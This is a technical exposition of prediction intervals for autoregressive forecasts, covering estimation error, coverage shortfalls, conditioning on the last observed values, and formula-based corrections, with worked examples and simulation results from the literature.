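Outside a few experimental settings, nobody has a second copy of the series. In his 1979 study of AR(1) forecasts, Phillips called the assumption of an independent copy "quite unrealistic in practical situations". Beutner, Heinemann and Smeekes (2017), in *A Justification of Conditional Confidence Intervals*, quote this remark and trace the assumption back at least to Akaike. They add that people who rely on it usually then use their one series for both estimation and forecasting, which violates the independence they assumed.

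### Redrawing the whole series

In a more realistic set of repetitions, we draw a new series each time, estimate φ from it and forecast that series' next value. This makes φ̂ and yₙ dependent, because both come from the same series. Magnus and Pesaran's exact errors are averages over repetitions of this kind.

In a stationary AR(1), the dependence between φ̂ and yₙ does not change the average one-step estimation variance to order 1/n. Knowing yₙ reveals little about φ̂, which is estimated from all n values, so the mean square of φ̂ − φ given yₙ is still about (1 − φ²)/n. The estimation variance therefore averages σ²/n, as it would for an independent copy of the series.

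In *On same-realization prediction in an infinite-order autoregressive process* (2003), Ing and Wei studied the harder case in which the true model has infinitely many lags and the forecaster fits a finite number k. *Order Selection for Same-Realization Predictions in Autoregressive Processes* (2005) extended the comparison with independent copies. In both settings, the one-step error exceeds σ² by about kσ²/N, where N is the number of observations in the regression, plus a term for the omitted lags. Ing and Wei found this agreement "somewhat surprising" because it does not hold in some other settings.

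Forecasting the same series used for estimation and forecasting an independent copy are not equivalent for a random walk, for example. If the forecaster correctly fits an AR(1) without a constant, the part of the error due to estimation in very long series is only about 15% as large (2/13.29) for the same series as for an independent copy. In a random walk, a last value far from zero usually belongs to a sample whose values are widely spread, which makes the estimate of φ precise. The estimate therefore tends to be most precise when an error in φ would affect the forecast most. The last value of an independent copy has no such connection to the precision of the estimate. Ing and Wei also cite work by Kunitomo and Yamamoto on stationary series, where the terms of order 1/n can differ substantially between the two settings if the model has a fixed number of lags that is too small.

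When the number of lags is chosen from the data, it too depends on the last values of the series. Earlier theory had shown that choosing it by Akaike's information criterion (AIC) is as good in the limit as the best possible choice, but only for forecasting an independent copy of the series. Ing and Wei proved the same for forecasting the series itself, when the true model has infinitely many lags.

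### Holding the last values fixed

A forecaster whose series ends at 5 may have little interest in how a method performs on series that end at 0. The remaining option is to fix the last p values at those observed and let the earlier ones vary. In the AR(1), the estimation variance then depends on the observed yₙ² instead of its average. The estimation variance for the worked series with different last values is as follows.

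| Last value | One step | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.26 |
| Average over last values | 0.03 | 0.14 |

A last value of 5 is rare because it is three standard deviations from the mean. When it occurs, estimation raises the standard deviation of the four-step error by 24%, from 1.52 to 1.89. The averaged figure implies an increase of only 3%. An interval that is right on average can therefore be much too narrow after an extreme observation and slightly too wide when the series ends near its mean.

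Fuller and Hasza derived the mean squared error given the last p values in 1981, up to terms in 1/n, for stationary series with normal innovations. The result resembles the usual regression formula for the variance of a prediction error, which for the AR(1) at one step is

σ²(1 + yₙ²/Σ yₜ₋₁²)

In the worked series, the sum of squared lagged values should be about 30 × 2.78 = 83. A last value of 2 then adds 4/83 = 0.05 and a last value of 5 adds 25/83 = 0.30, as in the table. Fuller and Hasza also showed that the regression formula and its extension to longer horizons give a consistent estimate of the error for both stationary and nonstationary series.

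Phillips had gone further for the AR(1) with normal innovations. As Beutner and colleagues recount, he studied how the least squares estimate depends on the last value and approximated the whole distribution of the forecast error given that value. Kemp's *The Joint Distribution of Forecast Errors in the AR(1) Model* (1991) generalised these results to several horizons at once. The errors of forecasts made from a single date are jointly close to normal, with an adjusted mean and covariance matrix.

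The mean needs adjusting because the bias of φ̂ also depends on where the series ends. Kabaila and Syuhada (2009), in *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Improved Prediction Intervals*, give the bias of least squares in a zero-mean AR(1), conditional on the last value, as approximately

(φ/n) · [yₙ²(1 − φ²)/σ² − 3]

Averaged over yₙ, the bias in φ̂ is −2φ/n, the familiar tendency to underestimate φ. For the worked series, the bias is −0.08 if the last value is 0, −0.04 if it is 2 and +0.16 if it is 5. A series that ends far above its mean probably got there through a run of positive innovations, and such a run raises the least-squares estimate of persistence. The bias of 0.16 is larger than the standard error of φ̂ (0.11), so an approximation in powers of 1/n is unreliable this far from the mean, and the table's variances for a last value of 5 are only rough.

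Kabaila and Syuhada show that this bias is sensitive to even a tiny change in the estimator. Least squares divides by the sum of squares of all observations except the last. If the denominator leaves out the first observation instead, the average bias is still −2φ/n, but to this order it no longer depends on the last value. The two estimators' biases therefore differ, to this order, only over repetitions that hold the last value fixed, not over repetitions of the whole series.

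Simulating with fixed last values is easy when the innovations are normal, because a stationary normal autoregression satisfies the same equation when run backwards in time. The simulation starts from the observed last p values, generates earlier ones with new innovations, and re-estimates the coefficients on each artificial series. Syuhada's *A Note on Prediction with Misspecified Models* (2012) did this for four AR(2) models, fixing the last two values at 0 and 1, and computed the coverage of upper 95% limits for the next observation. When the fitted model was correct, coverage was between 93.3% and 94.3% for 50 observations and between 94.2% and 94.7% for 100. Doubling the sample roughly halved the shortfall in each model. This agrees with Kabaila and Syuhada's proof that the coverage of the plug-in interval given the last p values differs from the nominal level by a term of order 1/n.

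### Kabaila's objection and the replies to it

The usual reason for holding the last p values fixed is that, when the coefficients are known, they contain everything in the past that matters for the future. Kabaila (1993), in *On Bootstrap Predictive Inference for Autoregressive Processes*, questioned whether this reason still holds when the coefficients are estimated, but also gave a way to make forecasts conditional on the last p values when the innovations are not normal. With estimated coefficients, the earlier observations matter too, because they affect φ̂. Two series can both end at 2 but give estimates of 0.6 and 0.8, and therefore different forecasts. If the aim is to use all the relevant information, fixing only the last p values looks arbitrary. But fixing everything that matters would also fix φ̂ and remove its sampling variation.

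The objection is stronger when the model is wrong. If an AR(1) model is correct, φ̂ contains no information about the next observation beyond that in φ and the last value. Syuhada gives an example where this fails. The true series is yₜ = 0.95yₜ₋₂ + εₜ, with σ = 1, and the forecaster fits an AR(1). Neighbouring values are uncorrelated, so if we know only that the last value is 6.4, the next one has mean 0 and variance 10.3. Syuhada uses an estimator that comes close to 1 only if the observations are nearly proportional to their predecessors. An estimate near 1 suggests that the last two values were almost equal, and the next value then has a mean of about 6.1 and a variance of about 1. In his simulations with AR(2) series, the coverage of limits from a fitted AR(1) ranged from 93.1% to almost 100%, and increasing the sample from 50 to 100 did not bring it closer to 95%.

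For a correct model, the main reply is that the dependence between φ̂ and the last values fades as n grows. Beutner and colleagues prove this by splitting the sample. They estimate the coefficients on the early part of the series, hold the final stretch fixed, and leave a gap between the two. In a stationary series, the two parts become nearly independent as the gap widens, so φ̂ keeps its sampling variation even though the final values are fixed. If the early part makes up almost the whole sample in the limit, the forecast has nearly the same distribution as one whose coefficients are estimated from an independent copy of the series. Neither distribution converges, because the last value keeps changing as the series grows, so the proof shows that the distance between them shrinks to zero.

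The usual confidence interval for the mean of the next value uses all the data both to estimate the coefficients and to condition the forecast. In the limit, it coincides with the interval from the split sample. Beutner and colleagues argue that sample splitting also removes the need for an independent copy of the series when constructing prediction intervals. This gives some support to the bootstraps described in *Prediction intervals for quantile autoregression* (2025), which re-estimate the coefficients on artificial series but forecast from the observed last p values.

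The result applies to long series, and Beutner and colleagues do not recommend splitting real samples. In the worked series, setting aside the last ten of the 30 observations would raise the variance of φ̂ from 0.012 to 0.018, and values ten steps apart would still have a correlation of 0.11. Phillips had already found this trade-off between dependence and variance in the AR(1), and the best number of observations to leave out is still unclear. The proof also excludes series with a unit root, where the dependence does not fade, and Beutner and colleagues advise caution with standard intervals for such persistent series.

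Kabaila himself later argued for conditional intervals in *The Relevance Property For Prediction Intervals* (1999), on the grounds that an interval should relate to what happened while the data were collected, not to what might have happened but didn't. Kabaila and He (2004), in *The adjustment of prediction intervals to account for errors in parameter estimation*, then proposed a way to compare an interval adjusted to have the right coverage on average with one adjusted to have the right coverage given the last observation. For each interval, they calculated the mean squared difference, over repeated samples, between its coverage given all the data and the nominal level. The interval adjusted for the last observation did better for one-step forecasts from a zero-mean AR(1) with normal innovations. This is good evidence for conditioning on the last value, although it covers only the simplest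 model and one horizon.

The same issue arises in estimating the size of the forecast error. Akaike's estimate of the final prediction error uses the residuals, the sample size and the number of coefficients, and does not separately adjust for an unusual last value. Kabaila and He found in simulations that it estimates the conditional mean squared error poorly, according to *On Estimating Conditional Mean-Squared Prediction Error in Autoregressive Models* (Ing and Yu, 2003). Ing and Yu extended Kabaila and He's alternative from the AR(1) to higher orders and proved that it tracks the conditional error more closely than Akaike's estimate does.

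A Bayesian avoids the puzzle by treating the coefficients as random given the data. A frequentist can instead keep the two sources of uncertainty separate. Faymonville, Jentsch and Paparoditis (2025) do this in *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series*, which covers series that take only separate values, such as counts. In such series an interval often can't have exactly 95% coverage. In their example, an air quality index runs from 0 to 5 and today's level is 2. Tomorrow's level is at most 2 with probability 89% and at most 3 with probability 98%. They therefore choose the set of values first, estimate the probability that the next observation falls in it given the last one, and put a confidence interval around that probability. The probability reflects future shocks, and the confidence interval reflects estimation error. To compute the confidence interval, they still hold the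 last value fixed while letting the estimates vary as if the whole series were random.

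## Why the textbook interval covers too little

When a forecaster fits an AR(1) to 30 observations, a 90% plug-in interval for the next value contains it only about 87 or 88% of the time. Snyder and colleagues repeat Chatfield's list of reasons prediction intervals tend to be too narrow: estimated parameters, non-normal innovations, outliers, a wrongly identified model, and a model that changes over time. Even if estimated parameters are the only problem, coverage falls for up to four reasons. The formula leaves out the error from estimating the parameters. It uses a normal multiple even though σ is estimated. The residuals understate σ unless the forecaster corrects for the number of fitted coefficients. Beyond the first step, the estimated ψ weights also tend to be too small.

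Coverage here is the average over fresh draws of the whole series, unless stated otherwise.

### A one-step interval by hand

For an AR(1) with an intercept, fitted by least squares to n = 30 pairs of neighbouring values, we can estimate the interval's coverage without simulation by treating the model as an ordinary regression with two coefficients and an explanatory variable that is independent of the errors. The answer is only approximate, because the explanatory variable in an autoregression is the series' own past, which contains earlier errors.

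The first loss of coverage comes from estimating the two coefficients, which puts the centre of the interval in the wrong place. If the centre is off by d standard deviations of the innovation in either direction, coverage falls by about 0.17d², because the end that moves towards the true centre loses more probability than the other end gains. The average of d² is 2/30, so the average loss is about 0.011. Equivalently, the forecast error has variance σ²(1 + 2/30) and standard deviation 1.033σ. A half-width of 1.645σ is then 1.593 standard deviations of the error, and a normal variable stays within that distance of its mean 88.9% of the time.

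The forecaster also has to use s in place of σ. With 30 observations, s is typically off by about 13%. If everything else were right, an s that is 13% too low would reduce coverage from 90% to 84.8%, while one that is 13% too high would raise it only to 93.7%. The loss is larger than the gain, so coverage falls on average even if s² is right on average. Student's t distribution allows for this because it describes a normal variable divided by an independent estimate of its standard deviation. With 30 − 2 = 28 degrees of freedom, the correct 90% multiple is 1.701, not 1.645. A t variable with 28 degrees of freedom stays within ±1.593 only 87.8% of the time.

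The remaining loss of coverage is avoidable. Least squares minimises the sum of squared residuals, so the squared residuals are on average smaller than the squared true innovations. In the regression, their expected sum is 28σ² rather than 30σ². Dividing by 28 corrects for this, but maximum likelihood divides by 30, so the variance estimate is 6.7% too low, s is about 3.4% too low, and coverage drops to 86.5%.

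| What the forecaster estimates | Half-width in standard deviations of the error | Distribution | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.645 | normal | 0.900 |
| The two coefficients | 1.593 | normal | 0.889 |
| The coefficients and σ, dividing by 28 | 1.593 | t, 28 degrees of freedom | 0.878 |
| The coefficients and σ, dividing by 30 | 1.539 | t, 28 degrees of freedom | 0.865 |

The three losses are about equal here. With more lags, the first and third grow while the second hardly changes. For an AR(4) with an intercept and 30 observations in the regression, the same calculation gives coverage of 0.860 with the corrected variance and 0.823 without the correction.

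Simulations by Helske and Nyblom (2015), in *Improved Frequentist Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models by Simulation*, provide a direct check of the AR(1) figures. For each of several positive and negative coefficients, they generated 50,000 stationary series with n = 30 and normal innovations. They used the corrected variance, for which the hand-calculated coverage is 0.878. The simulated coverage of the 90% plug-in interval was below 0.88 for every coefficient they tried.

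They also tried the interval that regression textbooks recommend, which adds the estimation variance and uses the t multiple. Its coverage was 0.894 even with a coefficient of 0.9, and slightly above 0.90 with negative coefficients. The simulation error was below 0.0003, so these departures from 0.90 are real, but they are much smaller than the plug-in interval's shortfall. Leaving out the estimation variance and the t multiple therefore accounts for most of the one-step loss of coverage, even in a persistent series. Similarly, the abstract of *Linear Autoregression for Prediction* reports a small simulation study in which the usual intervals were overoptimistic in small samples, while an interval that allowed for the variance of the estimated parameters had close to nominal coverage even in short series.

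### Why the shortfall fades in long series

For larger samples, a simple approximation replaces the t tables. With the corrected variance, the one-step shortfall of an AR(p) with an intercept is about

(z·f/n) · [(p + 1) + (1 + z²)/2]

where f is the height of the standard normal density at z. The first term in the brackets comes from estimating the coefficients and the second from estimating σ. If the forecaster doesn't correct the variance, the brackets contain another p + 1.

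For a 90% interval, z·f is 0.170, so the shortfall for an AR(1) is about 0.65/n with the corrected variance and almost exactly 1/n without it. At n = 100, the shortfall is about two thirds of a percentage point with the correction and one point without it. At n = 1,000, it is at most a tenth of a point.

The order-1/n result of Kabaila and Syuhada also covers longer horizons and other models. To derive it, they treat the interval's coverage given the data as a function of the parameter estimates and expand it around the true values. The first term is the nominal coverage, which the interval would have if the estimates were exactly right. The second is the rate at which coverage changes with each parameter, multiplied by the bias, or average error, of its estimate. The third is half the curvature multiplied by the variances and covariances of the estimates. An estimate is typically off by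 an amount of order 1/√n, but errors in opposite directions cancel on average, leaving the bias and the variance, which are both of order 1/n.

In their expansion, bias in φ̂ has no effect, to this order, on the coverage of a two-sided interval for the next value. Moving the centre slightly gains as much probability at one end as it loses at the other, because the normal density is equally high at both ends. Bias does affect the coverage of an upper limit on its own, even at one step, because there is no second end to compensate. At longer horizons, φ̂ also determines the width of the interval, so its bias affects two-sided intervals too.

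Simulations by Pascual and colleagues show how fast the shortfall shrinks as the sample grows. They used a persistent AR(2) with coefficients 1.75 and −0.76, normal innovations and a nominal level of 80%. For each sample size they generated 1,000 series and 1,000 future values of each. The table compares their results for the textbook interval with the approximation, in percentage points.

| n | One-step shortfall, approximation | One-step shortfall, simulated | Three-step shortfall, simulated |
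|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

Each doubling of the sample cuts the average shortfall in coverage by at least half, but coverage varies a lot between individual intervals. With 25 observations, the coverage of a one-step interval, conditional on the data used to compute it, had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points across series.

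### Longer horizons and the ψ weights

In these simulations, the coverage shortfall at three steps is more than twice the shortfall at one step. This is partly because the error from estimation grows relative to the error from innovations, as it does in most persistent series, and partly because the interval's width depends on the estimated ψ weights from the second step on.

Because least squares tends to underestimate persistence, the interval tends to be too narrow. Pascual and colleagues report that with 25 observations, the textbook interval averaged 2.53 in length at one step, close to the 2.56 that is correct when the parameters are known. At three steps, it averaged 7.31 instead of 7.83. This 7% shortfall accounts for about three of the ten percentage points of coverage lost.

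In the worked series with a known mean, the effects of overestimating and underestimating the coefficient do not cancel. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.8 and σ = 1. With an estimate of 0.7, the 90% four-step interval contains the future value with probability 84.9%. With an estimate of 0.9, the probability is 92.5%. The low estimate reduces coverage by 5.1 percentage points, about twice the 2.5 points that the high estimate adds, and low estimates are also more common.

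Helske and Nyblom also simulated AR(1) series of 40 observations, with coefficients of 0.35 and 0.65 that they had estimated from British and Spanish growth data. Their results let us separate the effect of the ψ weights from the rest. The middle column below uses the order-1/n formula for the mean squared forecast error and a t distribution with 38 degrees of freedom, but with the ψ weights treated as known.

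| Coefficient | Horizon | Coverage if the ψ weights were known | Simulated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| 0.35 | 10 | 0.883 | 0.881 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 0.883 | 0.881 |
| 0.65 | 10 | 0.872 | 0.850 |

With a coefficient of 0.35, the horizon hardly affects coverage. The effect of today's value is gone within a few steps, the mean is fairly easy to estimate, and both the true and estimated weights after the first are small. With 0.65, coverage at ten steps is five points below nominal and three points lower than at one step. About one of those three points comes from the larger estimation part, mainly the error in the mean. Most of the rest comes from bias and random variation in the ψ weights.

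For a longer series, with n = 100, a horizon of ten and a coefficient of 0.5, Helske and Nyblom report that the plug-in interval roughly achieves its nominal level. The hand calculation is consistent with this, giving coverage about a point below nominal. Estimating the mean adds 3% to the error variance, which lowers coverage by half a point. Estimating σ lowers it by another third of a point, and the bias in the weights lowers it slightly further. Helske and Nyblom decline to give a rule for how long a series must be, because the answer also depends on the horizon, the number of lags and the coefficients, and a reliable rule would require a massive simulation.

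### Which series lose coverage as the horizon grows

Helske and Nyblom simulated nine AR(2) models with n = 30, at horizons from one to ten, to see how the shape of the autocorrelation (the correlation between values a given number of steps apart) affects coverage. The plug-in interval's coverage was below 90% in all nine models, but the shortfall grew with the horizon in only some of them.

The plug-in interval's coverage was worst in series whose autocorrelation decays slowly, such as those from the model with coefficients 1.4 and −0.45, where it was very poor, especially at long horizons. In series whose autocorrelation alternates in sign, such as those from the model with coefficients −1.4 and −0.45, coverage was clearly below 90% but hardly changed with the horizon. One of the nine models, with coefficients 0 and 0.25, is close to pure noise, and its intervals also covered too little.

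The first two of these models have ψ weights of the same sizes, but in the second model every other weight is negative. The innovation variance depends only on the squared weights, so a forecaster who knew the parameters would use intervals of equal width for both. An error in the intercept, however, is multiplied by the sum of the weights. In the first model, whose weights decay slowly, the first ten add up to 12.2. With n = 30, estimating the intercept then adds about 4.9σ² to an innovation variance of 15.3σ² at ten steps, an increase of almost a third. On its own, that would lower the coverage of a 90% interval to about 85%. In the second model, the weights cancel almost completely, so estimating the intercept adds practically nothing.

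The same cancellation kept Magnus and Pesaran's exact errors lower for negative coefficients in an AR(1). It prevents most of the extra coverage loss at longer horizons, but not the one-step shortfall. When the forecaster estimates the mean, φ̂ also tends to be less biased for a negative coefficient than for a positive one of the same size.

The pattern extends to ARMA models, which add past innovations to the autoregressive terms. Helske's *Prediction and interpolation of time series by state space models* includes simulations of 5,000 series of 50 observations for each such model it tests. Ten steps ahead, the plug-in interval had coverage below 90% for every ARMA model with one autoregressive term. Among models with two autoregressive terms, coverage was usually higher where the autocorrelation alternated. A longer series does not always solve the problem. A model with an autoregressive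 coefficient of 0.65 was fitted to 84 minute-by-minute changes in the number of users of an internet server, and its plug-in interval had 86.6% coverage 15 steps ahead.

In 1990, Thombs and Schucany, who proposed one of the first bootstrap intervals for autoregressions, reported that coverage did not depend on how close the parameters were to the edge of the stationary region. Helske notes that they did not show the comparison and that it is unclear whether they meant the plug-in interval or only their own. In the results above, the claim is roughly true of the plug-in interval at one step ahead and false at ten. Vidoni (2009), in *A simple procedure for computing improved prediction intervals for autoregressive models*, also warns that the plug-in interval's coverage may differ substantially from the nominal value.

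### When non-normal innovations hide the shortfall

All the calculations so far assume normal innovations. With other distributions, a plug-in interval can cover more than its nominal level even in short series. Pascual and colleagues repeated their AR(2) simulation with exponential innovations shifted to have mean zero, so that most shocks were small and negative and a few were large and positive. One step ahead, the nominal 80% interval had coverage of 82.0% with 25 observations, 86.3% with 50 and 88.4% with 100.

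Estimation error still lowers coverage when the innovations are shifted exponential, but from a higher starting point. If σ = 1, these innovations are never below −1, so when the parameters are known, the future value never falls below a lower limit set 1.28 below the forecast. It exceeds the upper limit, 1.28 above the forecast, with probability 10.2%, so an interval meant for 80% coverage has 89.8%. Estimating the parameters lowers this coverage by 7.8 points with 25 observations, 3.5 with 50 and 1.4 with 100, so the loss again falls by about half or more with each doubling of the sample. The extra coverage is not much use to a forecaster who cares about both ends of the interval, because the misses are so uneven. With 100 observations, the future value was above the interval 10.8% of the time and below it 0.8% of the time.

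The surplus coverage also depends on the nominal level and the horizon. With the same exponential innovations and known parameters, the 95% one-step interval would cover 94.8% of outcomes, and its simulated coverage with estimated parameters was below 95% at all three sample sizes. At three steps, the 80% interval covered only 71.1% with 25 observations, because the forecast error is a sum of several innovations, which makes it closer to normal, and because parameter estimation contributes more error than at one step.

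In a third set of simulations, a tenth of the innovations came from a normal distribution centred far above the rest. The one-step 80% interval covered the next value 85.8% of the time with 25 observations and 89.4% with 100. The 95% interval covered it about 90% of the time at all three sample sizes, because it missed nearly all of the large shocks, and a longer series does not correct this.

Milder departures from normality have less effect. Helske and Nyblom tried innovations from a t distribution with five degrees of freedom and from the Laplace distribution, both symmetric with heavier tails than the normal. Intervals that assumed normal innovations had lower coverage than when the innovations were normal, usually by about a percentage point or less.

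## Correcting the interval by formula

For the worked series, the plug-in interval is 1.60 ± 1.645 at one step and 0.82 ± 2.50 at four steps. Some correction formulas widen the interval equally on both sides by adding the estimation variance to the innovation variance. Others move each limit separately, by the amount that brings its coverage to the nominal level. Widening is easier, but it ignores the bias of the estimated coefficients, which beyond the first step can reduce coverage as much as omitting the estimation variance does.

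### Widening the interval at one step

Regression textbooks give the following prediction interval for a new observation:

x′β̂ ± t · s · √(1 + x′(X′X)⁻¹x)

The matrix X has one row of explanatory variables for each past observation, β̂ holds the estimated coefficients, and x is the row for the new observation. The multiple t comes from Student's t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of observations in the regression minus the number of coefficients. In an autoregression, each row holds a 1 for the intercept and the p previous values. Under the square root, the 1 is the variance of the new innovation and the other term is the estimation variance, both in units of σ².

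For the worked series, with its known mean of zero, the earlier figures give a square-root factor of √(1 + 4/83) = 1.024. The t multiple for a 90% interval with 29 degrees of freedom is 1.699, so the half-width rises from the plug-in value of 1.645 to 1.74. More than half of the increase comes from the t multiple, which allows for the error in s. The corrected half-width would be 1.94 if the series had ended at 5 and 1.70 if it had ended at 0, while the plug-in half-width would be 1.645 in both cases.

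With fixed explanatory variables and normal errors, this interval has exactly the nominal coverage in samples of any size. If an experimenter chose the rows of X in advance, like doses in a drug trial, the error in β̂ is a sum of normal errors with fixed weights, so it is normal. It is also independent of s and of the error in the new observation. The prediction error divided by its estimated standard deviation therefore has exactly a t distribution.

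An autoregression breaks this argument because its explanatory variables are past values of the series. The error in the AR(1) coefficient is

φ̂ − φ = Σ yₜ₋₁εₜ / Σ yₜ₋₁²

An innovation enters the numerator of the estimation error at its own date and also affects the denominator through later values of the series. The weights on the innovations are therefore random, and the estimate is biased and skewed instead of normal. We also cannot treat the lagged values as fixed, because for a given φ they determine every innovation except the last one in the sample.

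In a long stationary series, the denominator divided by n approaches the variance of the series, and the weights behave almost as if they were fixed. A more persistent series needs more observations to reach this point. Helske and Nyblom accordingly find that the approximation is worst near a unit root, although even with φ = 0.9 and 30 observations it brought one-step coverage within one percentage point of 90%.

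### Widening at longer horizons

Beyond one step, the forecast is no longer linear in the coefficients, so the regression formula does not apply directly. The usual remedy is to add the linearised estimation variance g′Vg, derived earlier, to the innovation variance:

ŷₙ(h) ± t · √(s²(1 + ψ̂₁² + … + ψ̂²ₕ₋₁) + ĝ′V̂ĝ)

The forecaster estimates V by s²(X′X)⁻¹, which regression software reports. Each entry of ĝ is the rate at which the forecast changes with one coefficient. For the intercept, that rate is the sum of the first h of the ψ weights. One step ahead, ĝ equals x, and the formula reduces to the regression prediction interval.

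For example, Hansen's equation for GDP growth is 1.6 + 0.30yₜ + 0.16yₜ₋₁, and the last two values were 2.9 and then 1.8. At one step, the forecast's rates of change with respect to the intercept and the two coefficients are 1, 1.8 and 2.9. At two steps, they are 1.30, 3.14 and 2.67, so an error of 0.01 in the first lag's coefficient would move the two-step forecast by about 0.03. When a series has a positive mean, an intercept estimate that is too high usually comes with lag coefficients that are too low, and the two errors partly cancel in the forecast. Adding up the separate variances without the covariances in V would therefore overstate the error.

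The formula gives the following half-widths for 90% intervals in the worked series.

| Horizon h | Plug-in | Widened, normal multiple | Widened, t multiple | Widened, t multiple, mean also estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 1.68 | 1.74 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.61 | 2.69 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 2.77 | 2.86 | 3.18 |

The t multiple is harder to justify for forecasts more than one step ahead, because the estimated standard deviation then depends on the ψ̂ weights as well as s. No exact theory gives a t distribution in this case, even with fixed explanatory variables. Using t is still better than ignoring the error in s.

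Widening also doesn't correct the errors in the ψ̂ weights, so it cannot recover the coverage lost to them. In Helske and Nyblom's simulations with n = 40 and a coefficient of 0.65, these errors account for about two of the five percentage points of coverage lost at ten steps ahead.

### Several series at once

Economists often forecast several variables together with a vector autoregression, in which each of k variables depends on p lags of all of them. Baillie in 1979 and Reinsel in 1980 extended the correction to this case. The ψ weights become k × k matrices Ψⱼ, and the innovations have a covariance matrix Ω instead of a single variance. The innovation part of the forecast error then has covariance matrix

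Ω + Ψ₁ΩΨ₁′ + … + Ψₕ₋₁ΩΨ′ₕ₋₁

Without intercepts, and averaged over the last observations, the estimation part adds the sum, over all i and j from 0 to h − 1, of

(1/n) · tr(Bʰ⁻¹⁻ⁱ Γ (B′)ʰ⁻¹⁻ʲ Γ⁻¹) · ΨᵢΩΨⱼ′

Here Γ is the covariance matrix of p consecutive observations on all the variables, and B is the matrix that carries those p observations one step forward when there are no innovations. With one variable and one lag, each of the h² terms equals φ²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾σ²/n, which gives the AR(1) result. An interval for one variable's forecast uses that variable's entry on the diagonal of the total.

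One step ahead, the estimation part of the variance is kpΩ/n, or (kp + 1)Ω/n with intercepts. A model with three variables and four lags has 13 coefficients in each equation, including the intercept. With 60 quarterly observations, estimation adds 22% to each one-step variance and 10% to each standard deviation. For an AR(1) with an intercept and the same number of observations, it adds only 3% to the variance.

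The averaged formula applies to stationary series with normal innovations. Samaranayake and Hasza also studied vector series with one unstable or explosive root, so that the effect of some innovations never dies out or even grows. They showed that forecasts with estimated coefficients approach the best possible forecasts as the sample grows, except in the explosive case, but their formula for the mean squared error covers only stationary series.

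### Moving each limit to correct its coverage

The other approach starts from the coverage. Suppose we want an upper limit that the next value stays below with probability 95%. In a zero-mean AR(1) with known σ = 1, the plug-in limit is φ̂yₙ + z, where z = 1.645. An error e in φ̂ moves the limit by e·yₙ, so the limit's coverage given the data is Φ(z + e·yₙ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

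For small e, this is approximately

0.95 + f·(e·yₙ − ½z·e²yₙ²)

where f = 0.103 is the height of the normal density at z. Now average over repeated samples that end in the same last value. The average of e is the bias b of φ̂, and the average of e² is close to its variance v. Coverage is therefore about

0.95 + f·(b·yₙ − ½z·v·yₙ²)

Raising the limit by a small amount c adds f·c to the coverage. The choice c = ½z·v·yₙ² − b·yₙ cancels the error.

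For the worked series, v is 0.012 and the bias given a last value of 2 is −0.042, by the formula of Kabaila and Syuhada. The plug-in limit has coverage of 93.7% instead of 95%. The correction c is 0.039 for the variance plus 0.083 for the bias, which moves the upper limit from 3.24 to 3.37. The lower limit rises from −0.04 to 0.00 because the variance term changes sign there but the bias term does not. The corrected interval is wider by 0.039 on each side, the same amount as in the regression formula with a normal multiple. Its centre is 0.083 higher because least squares tends to underestimate φ.

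*Prediction and asymptotics* (Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox, 1996) presents this argument for models in general, building on work Cox published in 1973. It describes three ways to use the calculated coverage error. The forecaster can shift the limit, as above, or keep the plug-in formula but change the level. A nominal 96.3% limit should have actual coverage of about 95%, and in the worked series that limit is 3.38, almost the same as the shifted limit. The third way is to find a predictive distribution whose quantiles have the right coverage, usually one with longer tails than the normal.

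All three methods use estimates of b and v, because the true values depend on φ. The correction is of order 1/n and its relative error is of order 1/√n, so the remaining coverage error is generally of order 1/n³ᐟ², which is small in long series. If the future depends on the data only through a few quantities, such as the last p values of an autoregression, Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox hold those quantities fixed when averaging. To this order, fixing them changes the bias of the estimates but typically not their variances. A limit with the right coverage for every set of last values also has the right coverage on average.

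They check their general formula for the predictive distribution against a case with an exact answer, an AR(1) with known φ and σ but an unknown mean. The one-step forecast error is then exactly normal with variance σ²(1 + 1/m), where m = n − 1 + (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). Their formula gives a normal distribution with variance σ²/(1 − 1/(2m))². With n = 30 and φ = 0.8, m is 38, the exact variance is 1.0263σ², and the formula gives 1.0268σ². With n = 10 and φ = 0, the exact variance is 1.100σ² and the formula gives 1.108σ². The agreement is reassuring, but this is an easy case because the forecast is linear in the mean and the estimate of the mean is unbiased.

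### The two corrections compared at four steps

The difference between widening and moving the limits grows with the horizon, because at longer horizons φ̂ affects the width of the interval as well as its centre. At four steps, the same expansion needs the first two derivatives of both the centre and the width. The table compares the resulting 90% intervals for the worked series, with σ treated as known.

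| Horizon h | Plug-in | Widened | Limits moved separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 to 3.24 | −0.08 to 3.28 | 0.00 to 3.37 |
| 4 | −1.68 to 3.32 | −1.79 to 3.43 | −1.69 to 3.81 |

At four steps, nearly all of the correction is to the upper limit. When the estimate of φ is too low, the forecast is too low and the interval is too narrow, and both errors lower the upper limit. They largely cancel at the lower limit, because the low forecast moves it down and the narrow width moves it up. If the true φ is 0.8, the expansion gives an 8.3% probability that the future value falls above the plug-in interval and a 5.0% probability that it falls below.

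Adding variances cannot reproduce this asymmetry because the resulting interval is always symmetric about the forecast. By the same expansion, 7.6% of future values fall above the widened interval and 4.3% fall below it. Total coverage rises from 86.7% for the plug-in interval to about 88%, which is less than half of the shortfall. The nominal multiple would be right if the total error were roughly normal with mean zero, but φ̂ʰ is a nonlinear function of a biased and skewed estimate.

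With 30 observations, moving the limits also leaves part of the error. For a rough check, suppose that φ̂ is one standard error above or below its mean with equal probability, giving estimates of 0.87 and 0.65. The future value then exceeds the plug-in upper limit 8.0% of the time, close to the expansion's 8.3%. If the forecaster computes the correction from each estimate, the future value still exceeds the corrected upper limit 6.4% of the time instead of 5%. The limit needs the larger correction when the estimate is 0.65, but the formula gives only 0.11 there, compared with 0.72 when the estimate is 0.87.

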